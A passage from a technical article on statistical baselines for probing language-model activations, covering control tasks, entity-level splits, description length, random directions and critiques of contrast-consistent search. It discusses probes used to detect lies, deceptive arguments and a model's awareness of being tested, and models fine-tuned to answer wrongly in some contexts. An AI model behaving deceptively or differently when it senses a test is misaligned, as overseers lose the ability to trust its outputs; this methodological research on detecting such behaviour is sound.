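Shuffled labels are also random, but shuffling can give the same word different labels, so "run" could be an adverb in one sentence and a noun in the next. No probe can then do better than chance by memorizing words. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels, therefore shows whether a score could be luck, while a control task shows how much the probe can learn by itself.

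### What Hewitt and Liang found

They tested three kinds of probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018. One was linear, and the others were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks, with one or two hidden layers. Each cell in the table gives real accuracy minus control accuracy, and the resulting selectivity:

| Probe | Default settings | With dropout | Limited to 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
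| Linear | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 | 97.1 − 67.3 = 29.8 | 97.0 − 64.0 = 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 | 97.5 − 93.4 = 4.1 | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 − 93.2 = 4.2* | 97.4 − 94.1 = 3.4* | 97.2 − 81.7 = 15.4* |

*Selectivity as published; it differs from the subtraction by 0.1 because of rounding.

These probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the MLPs are far better at memorizing. Dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it made the MLPs slightly less selective. Cutting their hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary tags.

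On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the one-layer MLP did better on the control (93.0 percent) than on the real labels (92.3 percent). Hewitt and Liang still thought an MLP might sometimes be the right choice for this task, because the simplest probe reached only 89.0 percent on the real labels and may have missed information that is not linearly available.

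Selectivity also complicated a comparison of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer may represent grammar better, or it may just make individual words easier to identify. The accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, presents the second explanation as possible but not confirmed by the results. A truth-probe study that compares layers faces a similar ambiguity if the same names appear in its training and test data.

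### Why the control is empty when every statement is unique

Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 statements, each about a different thing, by tossing a coin for each one. The training labels contain no information about the test labels, so every probe scores 50 percent on average, however much it can memorize. Any probe with 80 percent accuracy on the real labels, whether linear or a large neural network, then has a selectivity of 30 points, which is just its margin above chance.

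*Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses a control of this kind when probing vision-language models for the answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. The control gives each question its own random answer, so the probe can only guess and should get about 25 percent right. The paper reports selectivity above 25 points as evidence that the probe's capacity doesn't explain its accuracy. But that selectivity implies only that accuracy was above about 50 percent, because even a probe with unlimited capacity would get about 25 percent right on the control.

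When Huq and colleagues shuffled the labels in their three-way task, average accuracy fell to 33.2 percent. They took this as evidence that their probes depend on meaningful labels and do not simply separate arbitrary classes. The result helps check for leaks in the evaluation, but a probe that had memorized its whole training set would also score a third on unrelated test labels. This misunderstanding is easy to pick up, since a survey of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs and omits the requirement that labels recur.

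### Recurring cities, names and templates

When items recur across statements, the researcher can assign random labels by item. For example, a dataset might have ten statements about each of 100 cities, covering the city's country, river, population and so on. For half of the cities, seven of the ten statements are true, and for the other half, three are. The dataset is balanced overall, but a city's name helps predict the label. For the control task, the researcher tosses a coin once for each city and uses the result to label all ten statements about that city.

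Now consider a probe that detects only the city and memorizes its more common label. The table shows its expected accuracy if the researcher holds out two statements per city, and if the researcher holds out 20 whole cities, ten of each kind:

| Labels | Two statements held out per city | 20 cities held out |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 70% | 50% |
| Control: one coin toss per city | 100% | 50% |
| Freely shuffled | about 50% | about 50% |

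The control task detects the memorization that free shuffling misses, but selectivity is now misleading in the other direction. Suppose another probe identifies cities perfectly, detects truth to some extent, and scores 80 percent on the real labels. Its selectivity is 80 − 100 = −20, although it scores 10 points higher than it could by memorizing cities alone. The control overstates what memorization contributes because the city is enough to predict every control label but only 70 percent of the real labels.

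The subtraction is fairer when each item has the same real label throughout. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) studied such a case in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, which used smartphone recordings to diagnose Parkinson's disease. They shuffled the diagnoses among people, giving all of a person's recordings the same label, and split the recordings at random between training and test sets. With voice recordings from 22 people, the AUROCs for shuffled labels centred on 0.95. The AUROC for the real labels fell in the middle of them, so the classifier was mostly recognizing voices. On recordings of people tapping the screen, the real AUROC was well above the shuffled ones.

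For truth, a restricted shuffle is a better baseline. If the researcher shuffles the real labels within each city, the city detector still scores 70 percent, and the probe has to beat that score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both controls on probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning help the model recover an answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they predict something beyond position. Their AUROC margins average 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

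A researcher can also measure the contribution of identity directly. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* trained a classifier only to recognize people from their brain recordings, then looked up the diagnosis of the person it named. This recovered the diagnosis of depression perfectly. The equivalent for truth is to train a probe to name the city, then look up that city's more common training label.

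### Why a linear probe can memorize

It may seem that a linear probe is too simple for this, especially a difference-in-means probe, which involves no search for weights. But high-dimensional activations make it easy. Suppose each activation is a component c for its city plus noise, and the components of the n cities all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. If half of the cities have the control label "true", the probe's direction is

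w = (2/n) × (sum of c over "true" cities − sum of c over "false" cities).

For a new statement, the product with w is (2/n)|c|² if the city is "true" and −(2/n)|c|² if it is "false", because every other city's component contributes zero. The probe's output therefore has the right sign for every city, whichever labels the coin tosses produced. An activation with 4,096 numbers has room for 4,096 such components.

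The same calculation shows that memorization weakens as the number of cities grows. The noise in a new statement shifts its score by an amount proportional to the length of w, which is 2|c|/√n, so the city's contribution relative to the noise shrinks as 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of cities halves it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues saw a similar trend, with shuffled scores falling as they included more people.

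Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes are relatively selective, but this may not hold for probes trained to detect truth. Their linear probe had to memorize one of 45 tags for each word in a large vocabulary, while a probe on a truth dataset may have to memorize only one of two labels for each of 100 cities.

### Splitting by entity

Keeping all statements about an item in the same set, training or test, prevents the probe from using memorized labels on test statements. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a small neural network that predicts from Llama's activations whether Llama's answer to a question about a person is correct. The network's AUROC was 0.904 when questions about the same person could fall in both sets. When each person was in only one set, it was 0.765 according to the paper's table, or 0.730 according to its text. Their own detector,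 which also measures how Llama reacts when keywords are removed from the question, fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. They note that the two evaluations also differed in their use of cross-validation, so shared people may not explain the whole drop.

Items shared between the training and test sets can also lower a probe's score. Under a random 80–20 split of Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset, the other statement about a test city has the opposite label and is in the training set about 80 percent of the time. A probe that memorized only cities would get all of those test statements wrong and half of the rest right, for about 10 percent accuracy. Memorizing cities therefore cannot explain high scores on that dataset. Yen saw the same effect with pairs of nearly identical examples that had opposite labels. At layer 8, accuracy was 24 percent when the split separated the pairs and 56 percent when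 it kept them together.

Keeping a statement and its negation together is not always enough. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) does this by keeping each combination of subject and object in one split, but that rule would allow "Paris is in France" in training and "Paris is in Japan" in the test set. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* instead gives every subject one true and one false object in the same sentence template, so the subject alone does not predict the label. A random split would still need to keep each subject's two statements together.

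When a statement mentions two items, a strict split can discard much of the data. In Marks and Tegmark's larger_than dataset, reserving nine of the 45 numbers for testing leaves 1,260 statements for training and 72 for testing, and the 648 that mix the two groups must be dropped. Memorization is a real risk in this dataset. "Ninety-eight is larger than …" is true for all but one of the possible endings, and a probe that memorized the more common label for each first number would be right 76 percent of the time. But splitting by number may not remove this shortcut, because a probe can learn that statements starting with a large number tend to be true and apply this to numbers it has never seen. An entity-level split prevents a probe from succeeding by memorizing arbitrary labels, but not from using properties that many entities share.

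*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, argues that it needs no control task because its training and test sets share no words and its probe is a single linear layer. The separation of words is a sound reason, since a probe trained on random labels for each word would score at chance on words it had not seen. Using a linear probe is a weak reason because linear probes memorize easily.

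Medical researchers also disagree about entity-level splits. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues that splitting by person is not always a valid substitute for splitting at random, because the split depends on a variable related to the data, so the training and test sets may have different distributions. It adds that if the people are few and very different, the classifier may learn too little to work on new people. Chaibub Neto and colleagues reply that the remedy is to recruit more people. For truth probes, the choice of split depends on the claim. A monitor used only on statements about 100 known cities can legitimately use what it has memorized about them, but a claim that the model represents truth should hold for cities that were not in the probe's training data.

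### The dispute over probe capacity

Hewitt and Liang recommended selectivity as a guide to choosing probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information I(T; R), the number of bits that an activation R reveals about a label T. Any probe gives a lower limit:

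I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy.

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, which is 1 bit for balanced true and false statements. The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. If a probe's cross-entropy is 0.6 bits, the activations carry at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits about truth, and a better probe can only raise this lower bound.

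Pimentel and colleagues also objected that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximizing selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though much of knowing a language is memorization. Hewitt and Liang had found that an MLP often mistook names such as "Environmental Systems" for plurals, apparently because it combined clues that a linear probe kept separate. Pimentel and colleagues answered that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so it was the better guide to what the activations contain.

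Different sentences almost always produce different activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information as the text. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and nothing about the model. They suggested that researchers should instead study how easily a probe can extract information, but did not define ease. For a truth probe, the claim that the model adds something to its input depends entirely on ease of extraction.

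Pimentel and colleagues also proposed a control that removes context from the activations instead of randomizing the labels, and used it to measure how much information the context adds. (Conditional probing is a related way to measure what activations add to a baseline.) For part-of-speech tags, BERT's activations appeared to carry less information than simple word vectors in six of eleven languages. This is impossible in principle, because the activations determine the word, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute it to limited training data. Truth datasets are usually much smaller. With 100 statements and 4,096 dimensions, a larger probe will often have a worse held-out cross-entropy than a strongly regularized linear one, so following the advice to use the best probe may mean choosing a simple one. The lower limit that a probe places on the information can also be zero, and therefore useless,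 even when the probe's accuracy is far above chance. This happened for three of the five models in *Cosine Misleads*, where the probe's cross-entropy was worse than that of a rule that ignores the activations.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between what the activations contain and what the probe learns. They rewrote the cross-entropy as

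cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL,

where KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones. A low cross-entropy can therefore reflect informative activations or a probe that has learned the task well. Subtracting the real cross-entropy from that of a control cancels the KL terms if the probe fits both tasks equally well, and this holds for either kind of control. Zhu and Rudzicz concluded that the two methods are nearly equivalent. But across more than 10,000 probe settings, the correlation between selectivity and the information-based criterion was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. That is about as high as the correlation between accuracy-based and entropy-based versions of the same control, but it is still weak agreement. The condition that the probe fits both tasks equally well is also unlikely to hold for small truth datasets, where 50 statements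 may be enough to learn a general direction but not the arbitrary labels of 100 cities.

### Measuring effort with description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for how hard the labels are to learn. The description length is the number of bits that a sender who knows the labels needs to transmit them to a receiver who has only the activations. In the online version, the sender transmits the first few labels without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block in fewer bits. After each block, they retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far.

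For 100 balanced true and false statements, sending the labels without a probe takes 100 bits. Suppose the first 10 labels cost 10 bits, and the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on the next 10 statements, 0.75 on the next 20 and 0.9 on the last 60. The cost is

10 + 10 × 0.74 + 20 × 0.42 + 60 × 0.15 ≈ 35 bits.

A probe that needed 80 statements to become equally accurate would produce a much longer code, even if its final accuracy were the same.

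Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a two-layer MLP. On ELMo's word layer, which contains no context, the probe was more accurate on the control labels (96.3 percent) than on the real tags (93.7 percent). But the control labels took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real tags. On the next layer, the figures were 515 and 96 kilobits. Across ten combinations of probe size and depth, accuracy on the word layer was higher for the control labels in eight cases, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. An alternative code, which includes the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, gave similar results.

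Description length suits truth probes because it directly tests claims such as Li and colleagues' that 40 samples are enough to find a truthful direction, and because it makes the researcher report performance at several training sizes. But it penalizes overconfidence heavily. A logistic regression trained on ten statements in 4,096 dimensions will separate them perfectly and may give extreme probabilities to the next ones. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.001 adds about 10 bits to the code, so ten such mistakes add about 100 bits, as many as it would take to send all the labels without a probe. The probe therefore needs strong regularization, chosen without looking at the labels still to be sent. A short code also does not identify the property the probe has found, since a probe that detects the word "not" would learn just as quickly if negation predicted the labels.

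## Random directions

A random direction is a probe whose weights the researcher picks at random. Unlike a probe for a control task, it is not trained, but the researcher scores it like a trained probe. On some datasets, such probes still classify about three in four items correctly once the researcher has chosen which end of the direction means "true".

To draw a direction uniformly at random, the researcher samples one number per entry of the activation from a standard normal distribution and divides the resulting vector by its norm. Projecting each statement's activation onto this direction gives the statement a score, and the researcher computes an accuracy or an AUROC from these scores. The researcher repeats this with hundreds or thousands of new directions.

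### Why the average is always 0.5

Suppose a direction w has an AUROC of a. Reversing the direction changes the sign of every score, which reverses every comparison between a true and a false statement, so −w has an AUROC of 1 − a (ties count as half). A uniform draw is as likely to produce −w as w, so the two contribute an average of

[a + (1 − a)]/2 = 0.5.

The mean AUROC over random directions is therefore 0.5, whatever the activations contain. It would be 0.5 even if truth dominated the activations so strongly that almost every direction had an AUROC near 0 or 1. Mean accuracy is also 0.5 if the threshold is the average score, because reversing the direction then reverses every prediction.

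*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports trained probes that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC of at least 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models. As a control, described in an appendix, the researchers drew random directions at every layer, using 10 random seeds and 100 prompts of each kind. The AUROC stayed near 0.5 everywhere, and they concluded that the trained probes' success was specific to their directions. That average can mislead, because it would have been near 0.5 in any case. The relevant evidence is the spread across seeds, which they describe as tight. With this many prompts, sampling noise alone gives a standard deviation of 0.04, and if the spread was not much wider than that, 0.7 is almost five standard deviations above chance.

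*The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a study of lie detection, scores 1,000 random directions on the same data as the direction under test and takes the central 95 percent of their AUROCs as a "random band". A direction clears the band only if its AUROC is at least 0.01 above the upper edge.

### What it costs to resolve the sign

The other informative quantity is the average score after sign resolution, which means flipping a probe's predictions whenever it scores below chance. Sign resolution uses one bit of information from the labels. Methods that find a line through the activations without labels cannot avoid this step, because they do not determine which end of the line is "true".

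If the researcher takes that bit from the test labels, even pure guessing will average more than 50 percent. The accuracy of a guessing probe on n statements has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and a normally distributed quantity lies on average 0.8 standard deviations from its mean. Flipping turns every shortfall into an excess, so the expected accuracy is

0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5/√n = 0.5 + 0.4/√n.

If a probe guesses at random and its sign is then chosen to give the higher accuracy, its expected score is 59 percent for 20 statements, 54 percent for 100 and 51.3 percent for 1,000. The threshold for significance also rises, because very low scores count as successes once the sign can be flipped. With 100 statements, a probe needs 61 correct answers for p < 0.05 instead of 59. For random directions, the upper edge of the 95 percent band in *The Geometry of Lies* is already the 5 percent threshold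 for these sign-resolved scores, since the distribution is symmetric around 0.5.

Choosing the sign on separate labelled statements brings a guesser's average on the test set back to 50 percent. But random directions can still score far above 50 percent for a reason other than noise.

### Why random directions can score well

Let δ be the difference between the average true and the average false activation, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Along a direction w, the class averages differ by w·δ, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The separation along w, measured in standard deviations, is

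separation = |w·δ| / √(wᵀΣw).

If the scores are normally distributed and the threshold is halfway between the class averages, the accuracy is Φ(separation/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of 1 gives 69 percent, 2 gives 84 percent and 4 gives 98 percent.

Now suppose the noise is equally strong in d dimensions and absent from all others, the difference δ lies within those d dimensions, and the two classes are 10 standard deviations apart. The separation along a random direction is 10 × |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between δ and the part of w that lies in those dimensions. For random directions, |cos θ| averages close to 0.8/√d:

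| Dimensions filled by noise | Average of \|cos θ\| | Separation at that value | Accuracy at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.0125 | 0.125 | about 52% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 2.6 | about 90% |

In both cases, a probe that finds the best direction is right more than 99.99 percent of the time. The random baseline therefore measures how large the separation between true and false is compared with the other variation in the activations. It can be near 50 percent even when the separation exists.

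Accuracy varies widely between random directions. With 10 noisy dimensions, half of all random directions score above 87 percent, but about 12 percent of directions score below 60 percent, which pulls the mean accuracy down to 83 percent.

A simple formula gives the mean when the noise is spread over many dimensions. In that case wᵀΣw is nearly the same for every direction, and averaging the accuracy over random directions gives

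mean accuracy = 0.5 + arcsin(√f)/π,

where f is the share of the activations' total variance that comes from the distance between the two class averages.

| Share of variance between the classes | Mean accuracy of random directions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% |

The number of activation dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so adding dimensions in which nothing varies would leave the baseline unchanged. Adding a strong irrelevant feature would lower it, even if a trained probe could ignore that feature. Rescaling the activations also changes the baseline, though it doesn't change the best linear probe's accuracy. A researcher should therefore test random directions on the same preprocessed activations as the trained probe.

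### Contrast-consistent search

Random directions became a standard baseline because of contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a model knows without using labelled examples, since people may be unable to label hard questions correctly.

CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It works as follows:

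1. Turn each yes-no question into a contrast pair, with the answer "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other.
2. Record the activations of both versions.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word comes last.
4. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimizing

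loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

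The loss does not determine the probe's sign. A probe that gives 0.9 to the true version of every pair and 0.1 to the false one has a loss of 0.01. The reversed probe has the same loss but gets every pair wrong. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labelling the predictions on each test set and reported the higher accuracy. They also described a way to determine the sign without labels in principle, using statements joined by "and".

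Across five models and ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 percent. The models' own answers, adjusted to give each option equally often, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. Choosing whichever sign scores higher explains little of CCS's accuracy above 50 percent, because most test sets had 400 questions, and random guessing with the same choice of sign averages only 52 percent on a set that size.

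The more serious problem is the contrast pairs. CCS predicts "Yes" when the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. For a linear probe, this depends only on the sign of

w · (activation of the "Yes" version − activation of the "No" version).

Everything the two versions share, such as the topic of the question, cancels out in the difference between them before the probe is trained. What remains should mostly reflect which version is true, so the between-class share of the variance may be high and random directions may do well. Burns and colleagues found something similar without the consistency loss, using the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. It averaged 70.1 percent accuracy, about a point below CCS.

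### Roger's untrained probes

The original experiments included no random probes, so Roger (2023) tested some and reported the results in the blog post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Roger took the random starting weights of CCS probes, skipped the training and applied the same sign resolution. The tests used UnifiedQA, which was trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text. On some of the easier datasets, the untrained probes averaged 75 percent accuracy.

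By the formula above, a mean of 75 percent would imply that truth accounts for half of the variance in the differences between paired activations. Trained CCS probes did better than lucky random probes would, but by a much smaller margin than their lead over 50 percent. Roger recommended that later studies use random probes as their baseline.

In a comment on the post, Burns agreed with that recommendation but took the result as further evidence that truth is a salient feature, since random directions can do well only if true and false are far apart in the activations. Burns also argued that CCS's lead is large when measured in errors, because going from 75 to 95 percent accuracy removes four out of five errors. He doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets, and recalled an earlier test in one narrow setting where they had scored close to chance.

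The doubt is reasonable, because Roger tested only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 percent. This selection favours datasets where truth is easy to decode, and probably raises the random baseline. Otherwise the two interpretations are compatible. High scores from random probes support the claim that the activations separate true from false answers, but weaken the claim that the consistency requirement was responsible for finding that separation.

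*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses Roger's random probes as a floor and supervised logistic regression as a ceiling. It also proves that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe has zero loss if it sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with the property and does the reverse for all others. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can compute such a property or that training would find it, but in experiments with planted distractors, CCS often found the distractor instead of the answer.

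### Twenty orthogonal probes

Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by training 20 probes in sequence, each constrained to a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. When the probes were trained on all datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, for example, the second probe scored 91 percent, compared with 92 for the first.

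Roger concluded that a model has many truth-like directions, and that it could be hard to identify the one that corresponds to the model's beliefs. Combinations of these directions often work well too, so even if each of the 20 directions is simply included or left out, picking one combination takes 20 bits of information.

Another of Roger's experiments seems to contradict this. Removing only the difference-in-means direction from the activations reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50 percent, so that one direction contained all the information about truth that a linear probe could use.

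Mennen, another commenter, reconciled the two results with an example. Suppose each number in an activation is the same truth signal plus a little independent noise. A probe that reads only the first number and a probe that reads only the second both work well. They are at right angles but give almost identical answers. Subtracting the average of all the numbers from each number removes the signal, so no probe works any more.

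Geometry limits how good such a set of probes can be. The squared cosines between δ and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so 20 directions with equal cosines can each have a cosine of at most 1/√20, or 0.22. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, a probe along each of these will be 91 percent accurate when the classes are 12 standard deviations apart. Two well-separated clusters can therefore produce 20 good orthogonal probes even if the model doesn't have 20 different notions of truth. Burns made the same argument without the numbers, and said the important question was whether the probes sort statements differently. We can test this by comparing the probes' predictions on individual statements, but not by counting directions.

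*Caught in the Act* (2025) trains probes to detect deceptive arguments and repeatedly removes the directions they find, to count how many carry information about deception. It presents this as a check that the probes detect deception rather than a correlated feature. But a correlated feature could also be encoded in one direction or many, so the count does not show which of the two the probes detect.

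Random directions also provide a null for how similar two probes are. Roger trained CCS ten times from different starting points and found that the resulting directions were similar, noting that a cosine of 0.4 is large for activations with 1,024 or 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so 0.4 would almost never occur by chance, though directions with that cosine are still 66 degrees apart.

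### What the CCS loss rewards

Roger found that CCS probes often break the consistency rule on new questions. A probe that always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.2. The trained probes sometimes had a higher test loss than this but still classified most questions correctly, so their accuracy must come from something other than consistent probabilities.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, traced much of the accuracy of Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) to the confidence loss, one of the two parts of its training loss. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b with the full loss and with each part alone, using five datasets on which CCS works well and 30 random starting points. Average accuracy across the datasets ranged from 87 to 100 percent with the full loss, 81 to 100 percent with only the confidence loss, and 60 to 70 percent with only the consistency loss.

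The consistency loss is weak by itself because a direction along which the activations barely vary can easily satisfy it. Every statement then gets a probability near 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair sum to about 1 regardless of the statements' content. The confidence loss pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, which favours directions with high variance. On a dataset of film reviews, probes trained with only the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component.

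Schouten and Bloem therefore looked for directions in which the sum of the paired activations varies little compared with the activations themselves. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it has an exact solution that doesn't depend on a random starting point. The new method matched CCS almost exactly on datasets where CCS was reliable, and fell between CCS's lowest and highest scores on datasets where CCS depended on its starting point. On one dataset of sentence pairs, CCS scored from 49 to 90 percent, and one version of the new method scored 82 percent.

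The reanalysis also shows that whether truth is the main source of variance depends on which token the researcher probes. On statements about cities, the first principal component of the paired differences classified 99 percent correctly at the answer word, as did CCS. At the full stop, one token later, the first component scored 51 percent and the second scored 97, while CCS scored 98, so CCS found a direction that the first component missed. Beating random directions at the answer word would be only weak evidence that the consistency requirement helps, because the direction of greatest variance works just as well there.

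The most prominent contrast may not be truth. On COPA, a test of everyday causal reasoning, the new method's first direction was 53 percent accurate and its second was 70 percent accurate. Schouten and Bloem examined the examples with the most extreme scores on the first direction and found that it separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones.

### Ten million random probes as a null for transfer

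For a transfer test, the researcher can choose a random direction's sign using the training data, then score the direction on the test data. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They then tested whether a probe trained on Alice's easy questions would still identify the right answers to Bob's hard ones.

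"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" drew ten million random directions, flipped those with an AUROC below 0.5 on Alice's easy questions, and measured the AUROC of each on Bob's hard questions. The resulting null distribution shows how well a direction would transfer if the researcher had used the training data only to choose its sign.

Here the average is informative, unlike the average without sign resolution. Let θ be the angle between the true-minus-false difference on the source material and the one on the target material. A uniformly random direction has the same sign on both with probability

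1 − θ/180°.

If the differences between true and false in the source and target settings are at right angles, the sign chosen on the source is right on the target half the time, and the average transfer score is no better than chance. The sign is right two-thirds of the time at 60 degrees and about 86 percent at 26 degrees. An average transfer score above 0.5 therefore means that true and false differ in a similar way in both settings.

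Choosing a direction's sign on unrepresentative data can also lower its transfer score. *The Geometry of Lies* points out that a direction scoring below 0.5 on one training set gets flipped for every test set, so its transfer score can be well below its average AUROC.

Mallen and colleagues concluded from the random probes that directions which discriminate reasonably well are "somewhat common", including some that track the truth in both contexts and some that track what the model will answer. Their best trained probes had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. Their main measure of success was the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers. The bottom of that gap was a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.53. This measure doesn't use the random probes, so a recovery of 75 percent doesn't show how many random directions would have done as well.

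Ten million random directions can be used to estimate the far tail of the distribution, but random sampling is a poor way to search for truth. In the earlier example, with noise in 4,096 dimensions and classes 10 standard deviations apart, the best of the ten million would be only about 66 percent accurate. A probe with nearly perfect accuracy on such data has found a direction that random sampling would almost never find.

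### The claim that random directions test

The null hypothesis here is that the method's direction is random, apart from its sign. Rejecting it supports the claim that the method found a special direction. To get a p-value, the researcher can rank the trained probe's score among those of the random directions, as in a permutation test.

In the running example, suppose the researcher draws 999 random directions at the chosen layer, uses the training statements to choose each one's sign, and finds that 200 of them classify at least 64 of the 100 held-out statements correctly. Then p = 201/1,000, or about 0.2, and there is little reason to think that training found a better direction than a random draw would. The activations may still contain information about truth, and its prominence there may be why so many random directions do well.

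Random directions could also score well by luck. If the activations vary mostly along a single line, nearly all random directions rank the statements in the same order or in the exact reverse. If that order happens to match 64 of the 100 labels, almost every random direction will score 64 percent once its sign is set correctly. A permutation test would reveal this coincidence because it shuffles the labels, but drawing more random directions wouldn't, because the labels stay the same.

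Random directions are also easy to beat with any method that favours high variance. The first principal component can beat most of them without using the idea of truth. It is therefore a more demanding baseline than a random direction for claims about what CCS adds, and it takes very little compute. Researchers also use random vectors as controls when they alter a model's activations, as Yu and colleagues do, but that tests a claim about cause and effect.

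### Training on random projections

Training a probe on activations projected onto random directions is different from using a random direction as the probe. For example, a researcher might replace the 4,096 numbers in each activation with 400 random combinations of them, then fit a probe to those combinations using labels. The projection is random, but the probe can still learn how to weight the 400 numbers.

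Such a probe can do very well. If noise is equally strong in all d dimensions, k random orthogonal directions together keep about k/d of the squared distance between the classes. With d = 4,096 and classes 10 standard deviations apart, the best probe on the projected activations would reach these accuracies, given enough training data:

| Random directions kept | Separation | Accuracy of the best probe |
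|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 78% |
| 400 | 3.1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 99% |

If noise and truth together filled only 10 dimensions, ten random projections would be enough to recover the best direction exactly.

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma gives a more general guarantee. In the version that *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) uses, n vectors of length at most 1 keep all their inner products to within ε, with probability at least 1 − 1/n, if the number of random dimensions k is at least

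12 ln(n) / (ε² − ε³).

For 1,000 activations, the guarantee requires about 2,600 dimensions at ε = 0.2 and about 9,200 at ε = 0.1, which is more than the original activation has. The guarantee is conservative because it covers every pair of vectors at once, while a probe only needs the two classes to stay apart. *ABLE* (2026), which compresses language-model descriptions of about 100,000 numbers each, therefore chose the number of random dimensions by testing which worked best.

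A high score on randomly projected activations is no reason to doubt a truth probe, because it shows that the information remains after compression. But if a single untrained direction scores high, the probe's training may have contributed little.

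## What the input already gives away: untrained networks and text-only classifiers

Instead of replacing the probe with a random direction, a researcher can keep the probe and replace the trained network, either with an untrained copy or with a classifier that receives only the text. Suppose a probe scores 80 percent on a trained model's activations. If the same kind of probe also scores 80 percent on the untrained copy, or if a program that counts words does, the first score is no evidence that the model added anything to the information already in the words.

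### Why probes can succeed on untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights, but its activations still depend on its input. Its first step replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers specific to that token. Suppose a researcher averages the embeddings over a text of L tokens, in which token t occurs c_t times and has the embedding e_t. Apart from a constant, the probe's score is then

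w · h = (1/L) × [c₁(w · e₁) + c₂(w · e₂) + …].

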